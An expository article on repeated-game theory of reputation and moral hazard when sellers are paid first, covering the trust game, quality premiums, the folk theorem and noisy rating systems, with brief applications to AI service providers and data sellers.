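# Reputation and moral hazard when sellers are paid first: repeated-game theory and its application to AI providers

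## What goes wrong when a seller is paid before delivery?

In most trade between strangers, one side has to perform first. A buyer on eBay sends money and waits for the parcel. A guest on Airbnb pays for a flat that the host may or may not clean, and a company pays an auditor whose diligence it cannot observe. After being paid, the seller decides how much care to take, and the buyer learns the result later or never. Reputation can discourage cheating because a seller who cheats loses the customers who hear about it. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* finds this mechanism in both the trade fairs of medieval Europe and the ratings of online marketplaces. Economists study when the threat of losing customers is strong enough to keep a self-interested seller honest. Their main tool is the theory of repeated games, which deals with players who face the same choice over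 and over.

Courts and warranties give buyers some protection, but they leave gaps. Some qualities are hard for a court to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger, an example from Klein and Leffler (1981), *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Even where a judge could measure quality, litigation is expensive. Warranties may cover only part of a product's expected life. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the example of a washing machine that is guaranteed for one year but that the buyer expects to run for ten.

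AI providers pose the same problem. A company that sells access to a costly model can send requests to a cheaper one without telling customers, and the switch is hard to detect because model outputs are random (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, 2026). Data sellers pose it too. In the market that *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes, the seller knows how good the data are, but the buyer can check only roughly and only after purchase. Without that check, the seller would have an incentive to exaggerate the data's quality.

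### A single sale

Suppose a good is worth w = 10 to the buyer, costs the seller c = 2 in honest effort, and sells for 6. Assume for now that honest effort always produces a good result, and that cheating costs the seller nothing and leaves the buyer with nothing. The buyer first pays or walks away. If the buyer pays, the seller then delivers or cheats.

| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
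| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 4 | 4 |
| Buyer pays, seller cheats | −6 | 6 |

We can solve such a game by starting at the end. By the second step, the seller already has the 6. Delivery would cost 2 and bring in nothing more, so a seller who cares only about money cheats. The buyer can work this out in advance and doesn't buy, because paying would mean losing 6 and not buying loses nothing. The two therefore miss out on the surplus of 8 they could have shared from a completed sale.

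Negotiating a different price does not help, because at any price p the seller keeps p by cheating and p − 2 by delivering, and so always gains 2 by cheating. A promise does not help either, since a seller who intended to cheat would make the same promise. The seller also suffers from this, because a seller who could give up the freedom to cheat would earn 4 instead of nothing. Klein and Leffler trace the problem back to Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after".

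In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the trust game, every equilibrium ends without a sale. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, calls games of this kind one-sided prisoner's dilemmas. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the trust game, the buyer would willingly pay an honest seller and refuses only to avoid being cheated. A remedy therefore needs to change only the seller's incentives, so it can work even when no buyer ever comes back.

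### Hidden actions and hidden types

The problem described so far is moral hazard, the temptation to act badly because the other side cannot see the action or write a contract that depends on it. Buyers also face adverse selection, because sellers differ in honesty or ability and buyers cannot tell which sellers are which. Tadelis gives Airbnb examples of both: a host skimping on cleaning between guests is moral hazard, while a host keeping quiet about a known defect in the flat is adverse selection.

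Under moral hazard, a seller with a good reputation chooses to behave well in order to keep it, whereas under adverse selection, the seller has turned out to be a type who would behave well even with nothing to lose.

Some trade can survive because enough sellers are honest, even though the opportunists still cheat. If a share h of sellers deliver whatever the incentives, a buyer who pays 6 for a good worth 10 expects to get back 10h, so paying makes sense once h is at least 0.6. Tadelis reaches the same 60 percent for a product worth $25 at a price of $15. To see what incentives can do alone, suppose instead that every seller is an opportunist and that the buyers know it.

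### What later buyers can do

Suppose the seller now offers one unit in every period, each time to a different buyer. The transaction repeated in each period is called the stage game. The seller is a long-run player because it keeps trading and cares about the future, while each buyer is a short-run player who trades once and cares only about that trade. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) treats this pairing of one long-run player with a series of short-run players as the setting in which reputation appears in its purest form.

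A cheated buyer who never returns has no way to punish the seller, but a feedback system lets later buyers do so. On eBay, for instance, buyers have sixty days to rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and the site shows the seller's totals to everyone. If later buyers take a bad rating as a sign that the seller will cheat again, it is in their own interest to stay away. Their suspicion is correct, because a seller who expects no more customers has no reason to be honest with one who does buy.

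The strength of the threat depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) notes that δ can represent either the time value of money or the probability that the game continues. A seller with δ = 0.8 might be impatient, or might be perfectly patient but have a 20 percent chance of leaving the market after each sale.

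Suppose that ratings reveal exactly what the seller did, and that buyers pay p as long as the record is clean and never again after one bad rating. A seller who is honest for ever earns p − c in each period, which is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) today. A seller who cheats now earns p at once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when

(p − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ p, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/p.

The seller in the example stays honest at a price of 10 if δ is at least 0.2, and at a price of 6 if δ is at least 1/3.

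The rule is simple because the seller faces the same choice every period. Suppose a seller plans to cheat eventually and is deciding whether to wait one more period. Waiting costs c today, because this buyer gets an honest delivery, and brings in p next period, when the seller cheats with the record still clean. Waiting is worthwhile if δp is at least c. If that holds today, it holds in every later period too, so the seller never cheats.

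The prospect of future sales can keep a seller honest only if no sale is known to be the last. If everyone knows that the seller will close after the hundredth sale, buyers expect it to cheat on that sale and won't buy. The seller then has no future sales to lose by cheating on the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that no price, however high, can prevent this. An uncertain end does much less damage. Rasmusen notes that if the chance of closing is the same in each period, a business that has survived a hundred sales can expect as much future business as it could at the start.

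When the condition holds, honesty can be an equilibrium, but it may not come about. If buyers expect cheating from the outset and never pay, no seller can prove them wrong, and that is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem, the central result on repeated games, describes the wide range of possible outcomes.

### The quality premium

Solving δ ≥ c/p for the price gives p ≥ c/δ. The price must exceed cost by a margin, called the quality premium, large enough to make future sales worth more to the seller than cheating once. With c = 2, the minimum price is about 2.11 when δ = 0.95, 2.50 when δ = 0.8, and 4 when δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.2 it reaches 10, the good's full value to the buyer, so no price the buyer would accept can keep a less patient seller from cheating.

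Economists had long seen brand names as a guarantee of sorts. Klein and Leffler proved that even perfect word of mouth is not enough to stop a firm from cheating. They assumed that if a firm cheats one consumer, all consumers know by the next period and never forget. Even so, a firm that sells at cost will always cheat, because it makes no profit on the future sales it would lose. They describe the premium above cost as a kind of "protection money", and credit Adam Smith with an early version of the idea. He wrote that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

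A firm that cheats may also sell more units than it otherwise would, because each one costs less to make, and this increases its gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler found that a high enough price still keeps firms honest unless the extra output is more than twenty times the honest level, at an interest rate of 5 percent. They thought such a large expansion unlikely because costs usually climb steeply as output grows, an assumption that is more plausible for factories than for software.

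Shapiro's version gives the premium an exact size. If r is the interest rate per period, so that δ = 1/(1 + r), the price of a good of quality q is

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)],

where q₀ is the lowest quality that anyone may sell. When the lowest quality costs nothing to make, this is c(1 + r), or c/δ again. The published article, Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, keeps the central conclusion that high-quality goods sell above their cost.

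With δ = 0.8, and hence r = 0.25, a legal minimum that forces even a cheat to spend 1 per unit lowers the price needed for honesty from 2.50 to 2.25, because cheating saves less. If there is no such minimum and a cheat can make three sales before buyers find out, the price needed rises from 2.50 to c/δ³, or about 3.91.

### Competition and the premium

Competition can remove a seller's reason to be honest, contrary to the usual view that it serves buyers. In a market that anyone can enter, rivals undercut one another until price equals cost. In the example that price is 2, at which the seller earns nothing from honest trade and gains 2 by cheating. Buyers who understand this stop paying for quality, and the good disappears from the market.

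Klein and Leffler reply that price cannot fall that far if buyers know a seller needs 2.50 to stay honest. Those buyers will take an offer at 2.20 as a sign that the seller plans to cheat, and will decline it. Firms therefore compete by spending money on assets that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign, or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. At δ = 0.8, the premium of 0.50 per sale, starting one period from now, is worth 2 today. Firms enter and spend until each has sunk 2 in its brand. They then make no excess profit over the life of the business, but a firm that cheated would still lose future premiums worth 2, exactly what it would save by cheating.

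Shapiro derives the same figure differently. A newcomer has no record, so buyers will pay only the price of the lowest quality, which is zero in the example. An honest newcomer therefore loses 2 on the first sale and recovers it through later premiums. Shapiro argues that the market needs this initial loss. If newcomers could charge more than the lowest quality costs to make, they could profit by entering, selling the lowest quality once and leaving.

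Both replies show that a premium is compatible with free entry, but it is less clear whether the premium survives real price competition. Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out that buyers can judge whether a premium is large enough only if they know the firm's production costs, which buyers choosing between unfamiliar sellers are unlikely to know. Klein and Leffler recognized this problem and suggested that conspicuous spending, including advertising, helps by showing buyers how much a firm has to lose. Rasmusen and Perri also observe that the model does not force firms to compete their profits away through such spending, but a firm that keeps the premium has just as much reason to stay honest. Kranton's *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (2003) raises a more damaging objection. It finds that competition for market share can eliminate the premium, and an equilibrium with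 high quality need not exist. It seems that a rating system cannot keep sellers honest unless they earn a premium worth protecting, which they may not in a market with very thin margins.

### Four assumptions behind the rule

Even with a healthy margin, δ ≥ c/p holds only if ratings are accurate. In practice, parcels get lost and careful work sometimes fails, so some honest sellers will be punished and some cheats will escape punishment because ratings are noisy.

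Ratings must also be honest. Dellarocas assumes that buyers report truthfully but concedes that the justification is weak, because a buyer who will never meet the seller again gains nothing from leaving a rating, whether honest or not.

Klein and Leffler also stipulate, in a footnote, that a firm driven out for cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Without that rule, the seller's only loss would be the cost of building up a new record.

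Finally, the seller has to weigh a saving of 2 today against a stream of later sales. This assumption is natural for a firm, but less so for the language models that act as sellers in the marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). Their behavior depends on how their prompts are worded, and a penalty large enough to deter a seller that calculates its gains and losses may not change it.

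## What does the folk theorem promise if each buyer comes only once?

The condition δ ≥ c/p assumes that buyers desert a seller forever after a single bad rating. Buyers could instead forgive after a while, or tolerate some cheating. The folk theorem describes all the outcomes that such arrangements can support when players are patient. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a standard modern version.

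### The theorem when everyone stays

Suppose first that the seller and the buyer both stay in the market and trade with each other every period. The theorem starts from what each player can secure without anyone else's goodwill. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible:

mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

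Here gᵢ is player i's stage-game payoff, aᵢ is that player's action, and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. In the running example at a price of 6, the buyer can hold the seller to 0 by walking away. Walking away also guarantees the buyer 0, so both minimax values are 0.

Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them on average by some mixture of outcomes, for instance by alternating between two of them. The theorem then says:

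*Take any feasible payoffs v₁, …, vₙ in which vᵢ > mᵢ for every player. There is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ between that threshold and 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which each player i averages vᵢ per period.*

The average discounts later payoffs. A stream of payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃, … has the average (1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …), so a steady 4 per period averages 4. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, meaning that players would want to carry out their threats if they had to. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition on the set of feasible payoffs that makes it possible to reward the players who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the player being punished.

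The theorem allows honest trade on every sale, which gives each side 4. It also allows the seller to deliver four times, cheat on every fifth sale, and still get paid each time. Over five sales, a very patient buyer averages (4 × 4 − 6)/5 = 2 and the seller averages (4 × 4 + 6)/5 = 4.4. The buyer pays even on the fifth sale because refusing would end the arrangement.

### What one-time buyers will not do

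A buyer who comes only for the fifth sale gets nothing from the other four, so that buyer doesn't buy. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, account for this by requiring each short-run player to choose a best response to what the others are doing in that period. They prove that under this constraint a patient long-run player can still get any feasible payoff above the minimax value, provided that everyone can observe how the others randomize.

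The constraint also limits punishments. In one of the paper's examples, the short-run player has an action that would push the long-run player's payoff down to −2, but it hurts the short-run player too. Only a lasting opponent could credibly threaten to use it, so a long-run player facing one-time opponents can count on at least 0. Boycotts still work, because a buyer who expects to be cheated loses nothing by staying away. A punishment that required one-time buyers to lose money, such as a lawsuit that costs more than it recovers, would not work.

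The proof constructs an equilibrium in phases:

1. Everyone plays the actions that produce the target payoffs. If a long-run player deviates, play moves to the second phase.
2. For a fixed number of periods, the others hold the deviator to the minimax value. If the deviator resists, the count starts again.
3. Play then settles on payoffs that are worse for the deviator than the original ones but still better than the minimax value. A further deviation leads back to the second phase.

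The third phase gives the deviator a reason to comply with the second. Deviations by short-run players need no punishment, because those players are already acting in their own best interest.

For a single seller, the second phase is a temporary boycott, and how long it must last depends on the seller's margin. At a price of 3 with δ = 0.8, cheating saves the seller 2 today, and each period without a sale costs it 1. Losing three periods costs 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 in present value, slightly too little to deter cheating, while losing four costs 2.36. At a price of 6, losing one period costs 3.2, which is enough to deter cheating. The permanent exclusion in the simple rule is therefore harsher than necessary for a seller with a good margin.

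### Why it matters who moves first

Fudenberg and colleagues show the effect of short-run players with a prisoner's dilemma in which one long-run player meets a series of newcomers, each of whom plays only once. If the newcomer moves first, cooperation can survive. The newcomer cooperates because the long-run player would otherwise retaliate at once, and the long-run player cooperates for the sake of future rounds. If the two move simultaneously, the newcomer gains by cheating whatever the long-run player does, and cannot be punished later because the newcomer has left. The long-run player expects this and cheats too. The same happens if the newcomer moves second. When both players are long-run, cooperation is possible under all three orders of play.

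Prepayment resembles the version in which the newcomer moves first. Suppose instead that the seller ships the good and then sends an invoice for 6. A one-time buyer who cares only about money will keep the good and ignore the invoice, whatever the seller's reputation. A seller who foresees this won't ship. Prepayment works better for trade between a lasting firm and one-time buyers because it moves the opportunity to cheat from the buyer to the seller, who is the only one with future sales to lose.

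### A seller who cheats at random

One-time buyers will not buy when they know the seller is due to cheat, but they may buy when they cannot predict the cheating. If the seller cheats on a randomly chosen fifth of sales, each buyer expects to gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 and is willing to pay. The seller again averages 4.4. If the chance of delivery falls to 60 percent, buyers just break even and the seller averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8.

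To earn 4.8, the seller must be able to prove that it cheated only on orders picked at random. This could work if a public lottery picked the orders and buyers could check the draw afterwards. Normally, buyers see only whether the seller delivered, so it could cheat on every order and claim that each was picked at random. Buyers therefore have to make the seller lose as much from each act of cheating as it gains.

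This requirement removes the whole benefit of random cheating. Let v be the highest average payoff the seller can get in any equilibrium. The first buyer pays only if the seller delivers with probability at least 0.6, so the seller must be willing to deliver. Delivering earns 4 today and, at best, v on average from then on. Hence

v ≤ (1 − δ) × 4 + δv, which simplifies to v ≤ 4.

The bound is the same for every δ below 1, so greater patience does not help. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example, the long-run player's best payoff falls from 3 to 2 for the same reason. Only a player who does not discount at all and cares solely about the long-run average can get the higher payoff. Noisy ratings impose a separate limit, even on sellers who never choose to cheat.

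Random cheating can nevertheless be part of an equilibrium. Let δ = 0.8 and suppose the seller delivers 60 percent of the time. Each time it cheats, a public lottery determines whether the next buyer stays away, which happens with probability 0.625. Cheating gains the seller 2 today, and the possible boycott costs it an expected 0.8 × 0.625 × 4 = 2 in today's terms. The seller is therefore indifferent between cheating and delivering, so it is willing to deliver at the rate that keeps buyers willing to pay. It averages 4, the same as a seller who always delivers. But two in five of its paying customers get nothing for their money, and buyers as a group gain nothing from the trade.

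### What the theorem leaves open

At a price of 6, a patient seller may be honest on every sale or on only 60 percent of them. It may also be ready to cheat any buyer, so nobody buys. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, and the seller's average payoff can be anything from 0 to 4, depending on the equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that reputation can support honesty, but it gives no reason to predict honesty in any particular market.

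Fudenberg and colleagues do not claim to predict which equilibrium will occur, but they suggest that with a single long-run player, a natural candidate is the one that player likes best. In the example, this rule excludes the market without trade but does not distinguish between full honesty and 60 percent honesty, because the seller earns 4 from both. It is also unclear how a large group would settle on any one equilibrium. In the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) mentions research on this problem for one-shot games but knows of none for repeated games. Assuming that buyers have slight doubts about the seller's motives can narrow the range of equilibria considerably.

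The theorem also assumes that the game has no known last period, because trade would otherwise unravel as it did for the seller known to be closing after a hundred sales. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that cooperation in a finite game does not always unravel. If the stage game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, players can agree to finish with the good one only if everyone has cooperated, so they have something to lose until the end. The trust game has no such reward because no sale takes place in any of its equilibria.

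Real people often do better than this. Fudenberg and Maskin cite anecdotes and experiments in which players cooperate for much of a long game with a known end. The unravelling argument seems to assume too much, because it requires every player to be certain that the others are rational and will follow the same reasoning through a hundred steps.

### Strangers without a public record

The analysis so far assumes that each buyer knows the seller's full history. In that case, as Wolitzky notes, the patience needed for cooperation does not depend on the number of players, so a seller facing a million one-time buyers needs no more patience than a seller facing ten. But that assumption is strong for a large market, and two well-known papers examine how much cooperation is possible without it.

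In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) considers a community in which people meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. They don't recognize one another, and they know only what has happened in their own encounters. Cooperation can still survive through contagion. Everyone begins by cooperating, but anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. A player who is patient enough therefore prefers to keep cooperating.

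It is hard to get victims to pass the cheating on. A player who is cheated in the first round knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, and may prefer to absorb the loss and slow the collapse of cooperation. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that Kandori's solution works only if cooperating with a cheat brings a very large loss, and that the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

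Ellison (1994) got around this by making the punishment milder. After each period everyone sees the same random number, and for some values there is an amnesty, after which all players cooperate again. Frequent amnesties weaken the deterrent against cheating, but they also weaken a victim's reason to hold back from punishing, because cooperation would collapse for less time. Ellison proved that when players are patient, some rate of amnesty always balances these two effects.

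The proof relies on the first act of cheating doing the most damage. Once many people are cheating, one more act mostly affects people who would have been affected anyway. Ellison therefore sets the amnesty rate so that a player in a fully cooperative community is exactly indifferent between cheating and cooperating. A player who has already been cheated does less harm by cheating, and so prefers to cheat in turn.

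Very patient players do not need the public random number. They can split the game into many separate games and play them in rotation. With δ = 0.99 and 69 games, each game is played once every 69 periods, so its effective discount factor is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.5. Punishment in one game does not affect the others, so it is milder overall.

Ellison's equilibrium breaks down if one player always cheats, though it can survive small, independent mistakes. Ellison acknowledged this, and Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a theorem about it. They show that if each player has a small, fixed chance of being a "bad type" who always cheats, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall almost to the level of universal cheating, however patient the players are. This happens because a rational player who decides to cheat for ever looks like one more bad type. A large community can hardly react differently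 to, say, 51 bad types than to 50, so it cannot deter that player.

Contagion works even less well between buyers and sellers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim who starts cheating at least gains from it in the next encounter, whereas a buyer who stops buying loses the gains from trading with honest sellers. Suppose there are 100 sellers and a buyer has just met the only one who cheats. The next seller is honest with probability 0.99, so paying 6 brings an expected gain of 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.90, while refusing brings nothing. The buyer will keep buying unless more than 40 percent of sellers have turned dishonest.

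Deb and Gonzalez-Diaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, found a way to make it worthwhile for a cheated buyer to refuse to buy. Their equilibrium begins with a long trust-building phase, during which a cheated buyer does not react. When the phase ends, the buyer refuses because he believes that the cheating began in the first period and that many others have encountered it since. As Pei describes the equilibrium, it also has a second phase in which sellers supply low quality and buyers trust them regardless. Buyers would do this only if they had a stake in the future.

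All these schemes need buyers who return, because the information about the seller's past behavior is held in buyers' memories. If each buyer comes only once and buyers don't communicate, the seller's past behavior has no effect on its future sales, so honesty cannot be an equilibrium however patient the seller is.

Kandori's other main result is therefore more relevant to marketplaces. If each trader carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the next partner can see before acting, a folk theorem holds again. Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, explain that each pair's labels and actions today determine their labels tomorrow, so nobody has to know the whole history. However, somebody must keep the labels up to date, and Ahn and Suominen give medieval law judges and credit bureaus as examples.

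Ahn and Suominen's own model does without such an institution. Buyers can identify sellers, watch some of their neighbors' trades and warn one another. Bad news about a seller then affects only that seller, so one who always cheats no longer brings down the market. As the market grows, each buyer needs to watch a smaller share of it. But if watching costs money, some sellers in a large market must supply low quality in any equilibrium with trade, because if every seller were honest, no buyer would pay to watch, and sellers could then cheat safely. If watching costs too much, trade stops.

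A record can also contain too much detail. In *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) study records that show past defaults exactly but only for a limited time. Buyers are supposed to punish a default by boycotting the seller until it drops off the record. But a seller whose record is about to become clean has almost as much to lose as one whose record is already clean, so the next buyer can trade safely. This shortens the boycott by one period, and the same reasoning then applies to the period before. Eventually no boycott remains and buyers can't trust sellers, at least in equilibria that withstand small random changes in payoffs. A vaguer record can restore trust by showing that a seller has defaulted but not when. Buyers then can't tell which defaulters are nearly clean, and the more recent ones make the whole group too risky to trust, so the boycott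 lasts.

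## How much honesty can noisy ratings sustain?

So far we have assumed that a bad rating proves cheating. In practice, honest work sometimes fails and careless work sometimes turns out well. Suppose the probability of a bad outcome is α = 0.1 after honest effort and β = 0.9 after cheating. Buyers see only the outcome, a situation game theorists call imperfect monitoring.

A permanent boycott after one bad rating works badly under these odds. An honest seller gets its first bad rating after ten sales on average. If buyers pay 9 until then, because a good worth 10 works nine times in ten, an honest seller with c = 2 and δ = 0.99 averages only 0.64 per period. It could earn more by cheating every buyer, since buyers who expected this would still pay 1 for a one-in-ten chance of a working good. Punishment therefore has to deter cheating without ruining honest sellers who were unlucky.

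### Dellarocas's marketplace

Dellarocas worked out how well a rating system can do at best. One long-run seller offers one unit per period to a new group of buyers, and each period has four steps:

1. The platform stores N ratings of the seller and shows how many of them are negative.
2. The buyers bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each buyer does best to bid what the good is worth on average.
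3. The seller, who now has the money, either makes an honest effort at cost c or cheats at no cost.
4. The buyer sees whether the outcome is good or bad and reports it truthfully. The platform picks one of the stored ratings at random and replaces it with the new one.

This is close to showing the negative ratings from the last N sales. Because old ratings are replaced at random, the seller cannot time its cheating for when an old bad rating drops out.

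In the example, every buyer values a good outcome at w = 10 and a bad one at nothing. If buyers expect the seller to be honest with probability s, they bid

G = w[s(1 − α) + (1 − s)(1 − β)].

Buyers pay 9 to a seller who is sure to be honest and 1 to one who is sure to cheat. A seller who could publicly commit to honesty would earn 9 − 2 = 7 on every sale, which is its commitment payoff. A seller who always cheats earns 1.

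### Why honest sellers pay for bad luck

Let L be the value today of what a seller loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one. Honest effort lowers the chance of a bad rating by β − α, so it is worth its cost only if (β − α)L ≥ c. In the example, L must be at least 2/0.8 = 2.5. But an honest seller also gets a bad rating one time in ten, and so loses 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 per sale on average. The best average payoff in any equilibrium is therefore

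(1 − α)w − c − αc/(β − α) = 9 − 2 − 0.25 = 6.75.

This ceiling does not depend on δ. However patient the seller is, the smallest penalty that deters cheating has a present value of 2.5, and honest sellers still incur it one time in ten.

In the best equilibrium, a seller with a clean record is always honest, so buyers can infer that its first bad rating was bad luck. They must still punish the seller, because if they forgave that rating, a seller with a clean record could cheat and be forgiven too. Buyers would then have no grounds to expect honesty.

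Buyers also cannot punish the seller by agreeing to pay less. They compete with one another, so if they expected honest service, they would bid 9 whatever the seller's record. Bids fall only if the seller actually becomes less honest after a bad rating. Dellarocas describes the seller as giving itself a reason to behave well now by "promising" to behave worse later if its record deteriorates.

With N = 1, the record shows only the latest rating, and the best equilibrium is simple. After a good rating the seller is honest for certain and bids are 9. After a bad rating it is honest with probability

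s = 1 − c/[wδ(β − α)²] = 1 − 2/(10 × 0.99 × 0.64) ≈ 0.68,

and bids fall to about 6.5. The fall of 2.53 comes one period later, so it is worth 2.5 today. Honest effort reduces the chance of suffering it by 0.8, which saves the seller 2, exactly what the effort costs. The seller is therefore willing to mix honesty and cheating at the rate buyers expect.

Over a long run of sales, such a seller has a clean record about 87 percent of the time and is honest on about 96 percent of its sales. Roughly seven in ten of its bad ratings come from honest work that failed.

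More noise makes things worse quickly. The table keeps w = 10 and c = 2 and varies how well outcomes reveal effort.

| Bad outcomes after honest effort / after cheating | Commitment payoff | Best payoff with ratings | Constant cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% / 99% | 7.90 | 7.88 | 0.10 |
| 10% / 90% | 7.00 | 6.75 | 1.00 |
| 20% / 80% | 6.00 | 5.33 | 2.00 |
| 35% / 65% | 4.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

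In the last row, honesty would still create an extra 1 per sale, but ratings cannot sustain any honesty because the penalties needed to deter cheating would cost an honest seller more than honesty is worth.

### How valuable the good must be

The penalty also has to be feasible. Bids cannot fall below what buyers would pay a certain cheat, so the good must be valuable enough for that fall to hurt. Let ρ = w/c be the value-to-cost ratio. Dellarocas's equilibrium exists if

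ρ > [δ + N(1 − δ)]/[δ(β − α)²].

With N = 1 and δ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 1.58, and ρ = 5 in the example. If the good were worth only 3, the next price for a seller certain to cheat after a bad rating would fall by 2.4, too little to deter cheating beforehand. The seller again needs a quality premium, and it must be higher because ratings are noisy.

Under any rating system of this kind, if ρ is below β/(β − α)², or 1.41 in the example, the seller can do no better than cheat constantly, however patient it is. But honest effort is worth its cost to the two sides together whenever ρ exceeds 1.25. These systems therefore cannot sustain honest service when w is between 2.50 and 2.81, even though it would be worthwhile.

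For simple sales of physical goods, the noise may be too small to matter much. Dellarocas suggested α = 0.01 and β = 0.99 for eBay, where an honest seller fails mainly through damage in the post or a misunderstanding. The required ratio for sellers who trade often is then only 1.04, and once ρ passes 2.04 the seller gets more than 99 percent of its commitment payoff. If half of all buyers leave ratings, the model predicts that about 1 percent of ratings will be negative. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that fewer than 1 percent of ratings in a sample of 36,233 eBay transactions were negative or neutral, and suspected that buyers were afraid of retaliation. Dellarocas argued that there might just be few unhappy buyers. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because frightened buyers would also leave few negative ratings.

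### Why a longer record does not help

The best payoff does not depend on N, the number of ratings shown, so a platform that shows only the latest rating can do as well as one that shows the last thirty. With N = 30, each bad rating lowers bids by only about 0.11, but it stays on the record for thirty sales on average and costs the seller 2.53 in total, the same as before.

A longer window can even do harm, because it raises the required value-to-cost ratio. The seller's honesty has to decline a little with every negative rating. In the example, the equilibrium exists only up to N = 217, because with a longer window a seller whose ratings were all negative would have to be honest less than 0 percent of the time.

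Dellarocas proved the stronger result that even publishing every rating the seller has ever received would not raise the maximum. The proof uses a method from Fudenberg and Levine's *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994) for finding the best payoffs that patient long-run players can reach when some of the other players are short-run. For a single seller, the method assigns a future payoff to each possible rating, none higher than the best equilibrium payoff, and finds how high that best payoff can be. A good rating should leave the seller's prospects at the maximum, and a bad one should lower them by just enough to deter cheating. Old ratings can't improve on this because they contain no information about the effort the seller is making today.

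Fudenberg and Levine also found that when the other players are short-run, a long-run player's best payoff is generally higher if everyone can observe its actions. In the example, it is 7 if they can and 6.75 if they can't.

The result depends on each sale having only two possible outcomes. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) gives a more general formula for a seller of this kind. If p is the probability of triggering punishment after honest behavior, q the probability after cheating, and g the gain from cheating, the seller's best payoff is the commitment payoff minus pg/(q − p). Dellarocas's loss is the case where every bad outcome triggers punishment. Suppose instead that three cheated buyers in ten receive an empty box, while an honest seller's box arrives empty once in a thousand sales. If buyers punish only for empty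 boxes and g = 2, the honest seller loses 2 × 0.001/0.299 per sale, which is less than 0.01. More detail about each sale can therefore help a great deal, even when a longer record of good and bad ratings does not.

Dellarocas also assumes that buyers know the seller's costs and abilities, so they have nothing to learn from its past about what kind of seller it is. If sellers differ in ways buyers cannot see, a long record also helps buyers tell them apart, which this model leaves out. The maximum of 6.75 also assumes that a seller with a bad record cannot return under a new name. Dellarocas finds that the maximum is lower when new names are free.

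Competition between sellers seems to matter less. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, the 2005 journal version of the model, finds that the results hold approximately when several sellers auction identical goods at once, provided there are many buyers. The number of buyers matters because competition among many bidders keeps prices close to the good's full expected value, so sellers keep the margin that undercutting would remove.

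### What lasting customers could do

The 0.25 loss from bad luck arises because each buyer buys only once. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that when all the players are long-run, noise need not reduce payoffs in the limit as players become more patient. Under their conditions, the folk theorem holds just as it does when players observe each other's actions.

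If the same customer came back every period, the seller could respond to a bad outcome by taking 2.5 off the price of that customer's next order. The seller would lose as much as in Dellarocas's market and have the same reason to be honest, but the customer would gain what the seller lost, and honest effort could continue on every sale. A one-time buyer has no next order to discount, so the seller's penalty has to come from a later buyer paying less, and a later buyer will pay less only for worse service.

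The theorem's central condition is that outcomes help identify who deviated. For any two players, a deviation by one must never produce the same probabilities of outcomes as a deviation by the other. If two partners produce a single joint result and slacking by either has the same effect on it, a bad result doesn't show who should compensate whom. The partners can then deter slacking only with penalties that hurt both, so some value is permanently lost.

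So for long-run players who meet these conditions, the amount of noise affects only how patient they have to be. But when buyers purchase only once, noise caps the seller's profits no matter how patient the seller is.

### Does frequent trade help?

A seller who trades every hour has more to lose from a bad reputation tomorrow than one who trades every month. Shorter periods bring δ closer to 1, which makes honesty easier to sustain when buyers can see what the seller does. When signals are noisy, a shorter period may also contain less evidence.

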